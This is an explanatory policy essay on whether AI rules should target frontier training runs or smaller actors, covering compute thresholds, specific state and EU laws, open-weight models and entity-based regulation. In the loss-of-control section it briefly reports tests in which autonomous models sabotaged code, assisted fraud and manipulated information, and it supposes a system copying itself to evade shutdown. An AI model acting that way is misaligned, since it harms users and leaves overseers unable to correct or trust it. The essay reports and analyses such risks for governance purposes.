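# Whether AI Governance Should Focus on Frontier Training Runs or on Smaller Actors

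## The two targets: the largest training runs and smaller actors

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and international agreements through which governments, and to some degree companies, try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does. Anyone writing rules for the most advanced systems has to decide whom to watch. A handful of companies carry out the largest training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Far more people and organisations obtain similar capabilities later, by building cheaper models or by modifying or using models that others have published. Some laws single out developers by the size of their training runs and others by the size of the company, while export controls try to keep the necessary chips out of certain countries. Writers on both sides cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, because it restrains states that want nuclear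 weapons more tightly than states that already have them.

### How a general-purpose model is made

A general-purpose model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large collection of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. These numbers, called parameters or weights, are set by training rather than by hand.

Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pre-training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, largely from the internet, and the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of it while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make each error a little smaller. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), this takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips (GPUs). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the result a base model, which has broad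 background knowledge but needs further work before it performs its intended tasks well.

Post-training follows pre-training and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Post-training used to take about 1 percent of the computation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 percent and many expected it to rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, such as letting a model use more computing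 power while it works out an answer. The last stage is deployment, in which the developer builds the model into a product, monitors it and keeps updating it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, for instance a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. (The same letters with "per second" attached measure the speed of a chip, and the two are easy to confuse.) A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

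compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments processed.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. One chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 700 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would need less than a month. The largest runs therefore require large, expensive and rather conspicuous data centres. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified over 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP, a scale first reached by OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

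After training a model, a developer can keep the weights private or publish them. If it keeps them private, customers send requests to its servers, and it can refuse a request, record it or close the customer's account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot cut off access to downloaded copies, and a user who dislikes the model's refusals can try to train them away. IISD (2026), a policy institute that summarised the 2026 safety report, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. Publishing the weights also lets universities and small firms do work they could not otherwise afford. Much of the disagreement over smaller actors is about these two effects of publication.

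### Few at the top, very many below

The number of companies that train at the frontier depends slightly on the definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five, all American, and estimates the total computing power each used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. It gives these estimates in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip.

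| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

An earlier Epoch AI review of developers with enough hardware for large-scale training also included Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but the list is short even with these additions.

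Few companies can afford the largest training runs. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's accounts are easier to follow because the company has filed to go public. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and $7.33 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts its commitments for coming years at about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing.

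These figures cover much more than training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that about two-thirds of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, and the rest to serving customers. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs for released models. So a frontier training run is the most visible part of a larger research operation, and a rule that applies only to the run covers a fraction of what the company does.

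Below the frontier, the numbers are much larger. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 by its own count, and it reports that users increasingly make modified versions instead of only downloading models (Hugging Face, 2026). According to figures quoted by Constellation Research (2026), Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 151,448 derivatives on the site, and 180 to 210 more appeared every day in the first seven months of 2026. This count gives an idea of the workload for an authority that wanted to look at each derivative, but it doesn't measure the number of developers, since one person can upload dozens and some are merely compressed copies. Users are also numerous. OpenAI's products have around a billion, and nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a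 year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five richest frontier developers probably had less than half of the world's AI hardware at the end of 2025. The rest runs recommendation systems, scientific models, less advanced language models and open-weight models, among other things. The frontier developers' compute, however, is concentrated enough for each of them to attempt the largest training runs.

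### Five kinds of smaller actor

"Smaller" only means "below the frontier", and the debate uses the word for at least five quite different actors.

Legislators who worry about burdening innovation are usually thinking of small laboratories, meaning start-ups or university groups that train their own models on modest budgets. Rules based on training compute automatically exempt these developers, which Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, policy researchers who summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier regulation, list as one advantage of such rules.

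Another kind of smaller actor is the well-funded company that trails the leading developers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese laboratory to come so near the best American models for at least another six months, and American start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were already building Chinese models into their operations. Such companies are small only relative to the American leaders, but the gap is large. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

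A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model may never pre-train one itself. It takes published weights, trains them further on its own data, such as insurance claims, and gets a useful product for a tiny fraction of the original cost. Most fine-tuning is presumably harmless, but it can also remove safeguards or add dangerous expertise without the original developer knowing.

Smaller actors also include malicious individuals and groups, who need neither a laboratory nor much skill. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Any rule that relies on these actors to cooperate will fail to restrain them.

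The last kind of smaller actor is a state with little compute. Over half of the known large-scale models in Epoch AI's database come from the United States and a quarter from China, which leaves less than a quarter for all other countries combined. A government without large data centres can still download an open-weight model for its army or security service to use. Foreign regulators cannot fine a government, so other states have to rely on diplomacy and export controls.

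A rule that restrains one of these actors may not affect another. Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that export controls on advanced chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build the clusters, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, that frontier models require. The controls can therefore hold back a state that wants its own frontier programme, but not a criminal group with eight chips or a firm that fine-tunes downloaded weights on a rented server. The case for "watching smaller actors" is vague unless its proponents specify which ones.

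### Three dangers

The choice of whom to watch also depends on the harm in view, and three kinds come up again and again.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system, for example by attacking a power grid or releasing an engineered virus. The risk of misuse is a reason to focus on malicious individuals and groups, and on whoever publishes the model weights they use. It is also a reason to focus on frontier developers, because their models tend to be the first that can give dangerous assistance, and criminals can open accounts like anyone else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons.

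Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts outside the authority of its developer or user. The concern here is with frontier developers, because they build the most capable systems and some of the relevant properties take shape during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users will generally have little ability to detect such properties, let alone correct them. Some evidence supports this concern. Reuters reports that in Anthropic's own controlled tests, increasingly autonomous models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information. Such tests show that a model can behave badly under contrived conditions, but they provide little evidence of how often it will do so in ordinary use. The danger also spreads beyond the developer if the company publishes the weights or a thief copies them, because every copy has the same flaws.

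The third danger, concentration of power, is that a company, or a government that commands one, gains so much economic, political or military strength that courts, competitors and voters can no longer check it. The obvious candidates are the frontier developers and their home states, not any of the five smaller actors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In a deliberately naive projection, it calculates that if the two started at 20 percent and grew a third faster than the total, they would hold about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI cautions that the chip and cloud industries may not be able to keep pace, and holding a large share of the world's chips is not yet the same as holding political power. But the usual remedy for misuse, restricting powerful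 models to a few trusted holders, adds to this danger because it makes those holders more powerful.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner draws a distinction that applies across the list of actors and explains much of the disagreement. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it.

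A frontier target is a policy aim that concerns whichever systems are the most capable at the time. Toner's example is a government that wants to know how fast the field is advancing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Each year, the government can look at that year's largest and most expensive systems, which remain few because they cost so much.

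A fixed-capability target is a policy aim that concerns one level of capability, no matter who has it or how cheap it becomes. One example is the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. When only three companies have a model that can do this, the authority only has to watch those three. Once such a model fits on a laptop, the capability is just as dangerous, but the authority has to watch everyone who owns a laptop.

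Toner and Fist had made much the same distinction in their earlier workshop summary, which gave two possible legal definitions of "frontier AI". One covers models at or beyond the current cutting edge, so it moves as the field advances. The other covers any model above a fixed level of risk, and over time it comes to include models far behind the cutting edge. They thought the moving definition was more workable and wanted it mainly to help governments see and understand what was coming. They also acknowledged that governments would need to manage both kinds of risk.

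As a first approximation, misuse seems to pair with fixed-capability targets and loss of control with frontier targets. But loss of control could also depend on a fixed level of capability. If some definite degree of autonomy is enough for a system to copy itself and evade shutdown, that level would become cheaper to reach, like any other.

Reports, tests, inspections and permits all take expert staff to administer, and governments have few of them. An office with fifty examiners could assign ten to each of the five companies in Epoch AI's table. To keep up with new Qwen derivatives, the same fifty would each have to review about four a day, leaving the existing ones unexamined. This difference in workload favours focusing on the frontier if smaller actors have to be examined one by one, but an authority can also work through the chip sellers, cloud providers and laboratory suppliers on whom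 many of them depend. The open questions are where limited scrutiny prevents the most harm, for each danger and each kind of actor, and whether scrutinising the largest training runs has to mean less scrutiny of smaller ones and the actors behind them.

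## Choosing developers by training compute

An authority with fifty examiners cannot test every model, so it needs an early, easily measured indicator of which ones to test. Most lawmakers who have written rules for advanced AI have chosen training compute. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois have each chosen 10^26 FLOP.

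### From an estimate to a legal duty

A developer can estimate its training compute before it rents a single chip. Researchers usually shorten the rule of thumb for pre-training compute to

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens, or text fragments. The 6 comes from counting operations. To predict one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about four more.

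The word "active" matters because many recent models contain groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of the groups for any given token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

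Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well over the European threshold. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published a newer example, GLM-5, in February 2026. Z.ai reports 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24.

On these figures, both models are subject only to the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, unless the European Commission decides otherwise, and none of the three state laws covers either one. GLM-5 is close to the European threshold, and the formula leaves out post-training. If post-training made up a third of Z.ai's total training compute for the model, GLM-5 would cross the threshold.

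Outsiders can check such estimates from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A run of 10^25 operations would therefore occupy ten thousand of these chips for more than five weeks, and longer in practice, because chips rarely reach full speed. A cloud provider can make this calculation from its own records without seeing the customer's code or data.

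*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and fine-tuning.

In the EU, a company whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Unless that argument succeeds, the company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking.

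### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main consequences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with the duties described above | In force |
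| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Model normally counts as general-purpose; documentation and copyright duties | Published in July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports on new models, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as California | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same, plus independent safety audits | In force from January 2027 |

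President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that had officially reached the order's general threshold, though one had probably crossed its lower threshold for biological models. They were unsure whether the biological threshold made sense, because researchers knew little about how such models improve with compute and a low threshold could cover a large number of developers.

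Models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations are presumed to warrant the heavier duties, but the Commission can also designate models below it. Its criteria include a model's capabilities, its training data and how many businesses and individuals use it. A smaller developer with an unusually capable or popular model could therefore face the same duties.

The Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. DeepSeek-V3 used about 33 times that much compute. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the original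 compute, according to Heim and Koessler, and the largest share they knew of for a big model was about 14 percent. A firm that fine-tunes downloaded weights on insurance claims therefore doesn't take on a provider's duties, and neither does anyone who uses a similarly small amount of compute to remove the safeguards.

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same definition and counting rule. The Illinois act has them too, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. That act,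 which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Under the New York bill, the developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases the model. It must also tell a state office about any critical safety incident within 72 hours, and an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with revenue above a threshold.

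The California and New York definitions of a frontier developer suggest that a firm fine-tuning someone else's frontier model does not inherit the compute from the original run, even though the model's total includes it. Both definitions refer to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A firm that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^23 of its own has used only 10^23.

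According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model. Distillation means training a second, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it is one of the main ways a smaller actor can get near-frontier performance with little compute. The amended act no longer mentions distillation.

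### Compute as an initial filter

These rules use a threshold of 10^26 operations as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe the link between compute and risk as a series of imperfect correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier.

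The correlation between compute and loss is the best established, because researchers have measured it across many models and found regular curves, known as scaling laws. Capabilities increase less smoothly with compute. The law journal article cites GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model whose smaller versions were nearly useless at arithmetic, with performance jumping once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Risk is even harder to predict from compute, since it also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well others can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

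Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute on practical grounds. Developers know in advance how much they will use and can estimate it with one short calculation. They also can't easily manipulate it, since training with less compute, using the same methods, produces a weaker model. Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but they require at least a partly trained model, plenty of time and some confidence that nobody has deliberately tuned the model to do badly. Heim and Koessler therefore propose that regulators use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then use evaluations of those models to decide which safeguards they need. They think a cruder indicator should have less burdensome and less definitive consequences.

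*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommends that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The laws in the table mostly respect that limit. They require developers to report, test and plan, and none forbids a company from training or releasing a model merely because it is large. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks comes closest to being an exception, and Heim and Koessler want the detailed codes of practice to tie specific safeguards to test results.

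But a filter can include harmless models or miss dangerous ones. If a harmless model is above the threshold, the developer spends money on tests and reports, and the tests will probably show that the model is harmless. If a dangerous model is below it, nobody has to test it, and the mistake may come to light only after an accident or an attack. Calling compute "only a filter" is therefore a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but a much weaker one to the complaint that they miss some.

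### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the fixed thresholds. They projected the total compute that developers will use for training each year and divided it among runs of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. With 90 percent confidence, they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP (median 165) and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (median 81) by the end of 2028. They also expect each year to add more models than the last.

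The early part of this growth has already happened. A handful of models had crossed 10^25 in mid-2024, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified over 30. If the number grew at a constant rate from then to Kumar and Manning's median, it would reach about 60 at the end of 2026. Counts like these are probably too low, because they include only models that developers have announced and often rely on outsiders' estimates.

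Falling compute prices also make a training run of a given size affordable to more developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They cite evidence that the compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. At that pace, the chips for the smaller run would cost less than $2 million in 2028, which many start-ups can afford.

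The forecast's assumption about how companies will divide their compute is less certain. OpenAI's plan to triple its compute budget in 2026 fits the assumption that the total keeps growing, but the company could spend the money on a few very large runs, many medium ones, or serving customers. The historical pattern comes from years when pre-training used nearly all of a model's compute, and that has been changing.

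Kumar and Manning count models, and one company can produce several. If ten companies produced all 81 models above 10^26, each would have about eight and could use much the same safety plan for all of them. Even 306 models would be few compared with the more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. A fixed threshold will give regulators more work every year, as Kumar and Manning warn, but for the rest of this decade that should still be far less work than examining smaller actors one by one.

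### Whether compute predicts risk

In the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changes so quickly, that fixed thresholds will probably fail. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which builds language models for businesses.

Much of Hooker's evidence is about small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard for open-weight models, she found that a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. She attributes such results to cleaner data, better training methods and techniques applied after pre-training.

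Parameter counts exaggerate the difference, however. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. The formula C = 6ND gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Llama outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute. This is still a striking result, but the two models came from different developers and Llama came out several months later. The comparison is good evidence that the same amount of compute produces more capability as methods improve, which is a problem for any compute threshold fixed in a statute. It is weaker evidence against using compute to choose developers at all, because it doesn't show that a developer with the best current methods would gain nothing from a larger run.

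Hooker also notes that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler's reconstruction more or less confirms this. In 2024, the largest known runs lay between 10^25 and 10^26. The American order targeted models beyond anything yet built, while the EU wanted to include the best existing ones. Both numbers make sense as descriptions of the frontier in that year, but no one had found that danger begins at either level.

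She also warned that laws didn't specify how to count operations, which would invite manipulation. This is less of a problem now that the state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the preamble of the EU act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's outputs, is still hard to count. The European count includes the work of generating those outputs if a company uses its own model, but if it collects answers from a competitor's model, somebody else did most of the computing behind them.

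Some risks do not require large models. Hooker notes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but that both effects also occur in models far below the legal thresholds. Heim and Koessler agree and conclude that most AI rules, including those on discrimination, privacy and copyright, should not depend on compute. The dispute is about the severe risks for which lawmakers wrote the thresholds.

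Regulators who gave up on compute would need another way to decide which models to test. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would crush start-ups, which could not pay for the tests, and would waste most of the effort on models that obviously lack such capabilities. This seems right as long as thorough tests are expensive. Hooker proposes an index that combines several measures of performance. It would describe a finished model better than compute does, but a regulator could not calculate it before training.

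### Compute as a cost

Dean Ball objects to the incentives that compute thresholds create. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he contrasts the thresholds with American banking law, which regulates banks more tightly as they grow. Banks mostly put up with the rules because they want to grow anyway. Developers already want to get the same result with less compute because it is an expense, and a threshold gives them another reason to use less. Ball mentions a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

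Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are ordinary progress and should not count as evasion. This distinction matters little to a regulator who worries about a fixed level of capability, since a model that can help build a weapon is equally dangerous whether evasion or better methods kept it below the threshold.

At the top of the market, though, the incentive to economise has had surprisingly little effect on total compute. The compute used in the largest runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024 even as methods became more efficient, because developers used the savings to train better models. A company planning a run of 10^27 operations is unlikely to shrink it by 90 percent to avoid filing reports, but one planning 1.1 × 10^26 might well trim it slightly. The distortion is therefore likely to be greatest near the threshold, where the companies trailing the leaders may be.

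Ball's larger argument is that lawmakers face a dilemma. If they raise the threshold along with the frontier, the rules apply only to the largest companies, while others soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it at 10^26, the rules eventually apply to much of the industry. He thinks the first option does little for safety and the second costs too much.

Toner's distinction between targets partly answers Ball's objection. A government that wants to know what the most advanced systems can do should raise the threshold, and it can safely ignore last year's models. A government that wants to keep one dangerous capability out of circulation can't rely on a rising threshold or even a fixed one, because better methods reduce the compute needed for that capability below any threshold lawmakers choose. It would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would cover more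 and more small developers, so Ball's objection largely holds for this second aim.

He also assumes that the largest companies already take safety seriously, so rules for them would add little. Some may, but outsiders cannot confirm it without the kind of information that reporting rules provide. Ball would accept reporting requirements at the frontier, so his position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than his title suggests.

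### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

In 2024, most of what regulators could infer about a model from its compute came from the size of its pre-training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that this was convenient because pre-training needed scarce chips that only a few companies had, and because scaling laws roughly predicted the result. The paper cites reports that larger runs were disappointing their developers, while models trained to reason step by step kept improving. Caputo argues that if this continued, more companies would reach the frontier by more routes, and regulators could no longer rely on knowing which few to monitor.

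Reinforcement learning takes place before release, on the developer's own computers, so a law can count its compute toward a threshold. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised against counting post-training compute, partly because it was so small and partly because downstream companies repeat post-training many times. The first reason is weaker now that post-training takes a much larger share of compute. A model with 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning is a frontier model under the California statute, but would not be if only pre-training counted.

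Adding up operations still understates the effect of techniques applied after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training might perform like an unimproved model of 10^26 or more, although its official total has barely changed. They suggest that regulators could allow for this by setting thresholds about a factor of ten lower. They doubt that such techniques would let a model overtake rivals with vastly more pre-training, since the rivals can use them too.

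Compute at the time of use is a harder problem. A user can let a model reason for longer, or generate a hundred answers and keep the best one, and get results that the same model could not produce at its first attempt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this, along with distillation and cheap fine-tuning, among the developments that weaken training thresholds. The amount of compute varies by request, and the developer of an open-weight model never learns how much was used. Transformer's article suggests that laws could count this compute as well, but it isn't clear whose requests would go into the total. Evaluators can do better by giving a model ample compute during tests, though they still need a way to choose which models to test. Changing the training threshold would not solve the problem, because training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses afterward.

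OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of both changes. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had found that, at that time, extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought larger gains than another increase in pre-training. However, Epoch AI expected later models to resume the upward trend in training compute.

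A compute threshold can leave a company's best model outside the law. Under the state definitions, a company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, but it has to publish reports and disclose incidents only for its frontier models. If it then trained a better model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to report accidents with the old model but could stay silent about the new one. The new model would still be well above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

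### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A legislature can also define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for instance as one tenth of it. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule would cover models above 5 × 10^25, and the threshold would rise with the next record. Kumar and Manning's median estimates are that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The workload would stay almost level, while under a fixed threshold it would keep growing. A model trained with somewhat less compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 probably was, would also remain covered if it was within a factor of ten of the record.

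Hooker prefers a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, likewise recommends thresholds that adjust over time. A percentile depends heavily on which models are counted. The top 1 percent is ten models out of a thousand but a thousand out of a hundred thousand, so adding many tiny models would bring medium-sized ones into the top group. Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run avoids this problem.

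A threshold set relative to the largest training run would require developers to know the size of that run, which its owner may want to keep secret. A regulator could solve this by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing a new threshold every few months. The EU has a slower procedure, in which the Commission may amend the 10^25 figure to keep up with technical progress. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic rule if they learn that smaller models are more dangerous than they had thought, or larger models less dangerous.

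A moving threshold works well for targeting the frontier but badly for targeting a fixed level of capability. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Once the largest run reaches 2 × 10^27 FLOP, new 10^26 FLOP models fall outside the rule, although they are just as dangerous and many more developers can afford to train them. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges this gap even though its threshold is fixed. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

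## Choosing developers by company size, and requiring permission to release

California, New York and Illinois consider company size as well as the threshold of 10^26 training operations, and they impose the heavier duties only on large businesses with large models. Some policy researchers would make company size the main criterion. Their approach, called entity-based regulation, applies rules to a company based on features such as its revenue or research spending.

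Legislators also have to decide what the chosen companies must do. The state laws require reports and plans, and Illinois also requires audits. A licensing law would require a company to get an authority's permission before training or releasing a model. Critics say that licensing would protect the companies already at the top. The strength of this objection depends partly on which companies would need a licence.

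### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the danger comes from a developer's whole activity rather than from any single model. In one of their examples, a company has a powerful autonomous agent without secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that contains it. The two could be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. In other examples, the model hardly matters. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage safety-critical software, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety procedure. A rule about how to handle each large model would not address any of these risks.

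This is a good reason to write duties for the whole company, but not yet a reason to choose companies by size. A law can select companies that develop a large model and then regulate everything they do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that combination as a sensible intermediate step, and the state laws already resemble it.

They also argue that models change too fast for a statute to define them. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, every customer's request might count as training. Even "new model" is hard to define, since developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models. A law that requires a report for each new model depends on that definition, but a law addressed to the company could require regular reports on any dangerous capabilities the company has found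 in any of its systems, plus a notice when it makes a major decision between reports.

Development spending is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI last year, or plans to this year. Someone would have to decide how much of a shared data centre's cost counts as development rather than serving customers, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to understate the development share.

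Spending is not especially stable either. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, although Ball and Ramakrishnan expect spending to change more slowly than the models do. The better argument for a spending test is that few companies can spend $1 billion a year on AI research, so a regulator could quickly work out which ones do. For the same reason, a regulator would easily notice a company that split itself up to stay below the threshold, and courts already have ways of treating the resulting companies as one.

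Ball and Ramakrishnan's third argument is an analogy with finance. American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside the company can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines product by product, because a pill that has left the factory doesn't normally become more dangerous when the manufacturer becomes careless. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because a system with hundreds of millions of users constantly faces new kinds of attack, and the developer has to keep monitoring and repairing it.

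The analogy works well for a company that keeps its weights private. An open-weight model is more like the pill, since the developer's later conduct has little effect on copies already downloaded. So the argument is weakest for the trailing open-weight companies, whose models many of the smaller actors use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules for the largest companies would still be necessary, but might not be enough, if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They admit that they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. Strict controls on possessing and using such models might threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. In Toner's terms, entity-based regulation suits a frontier target but leaves most of a fixed-capability target to other measures.

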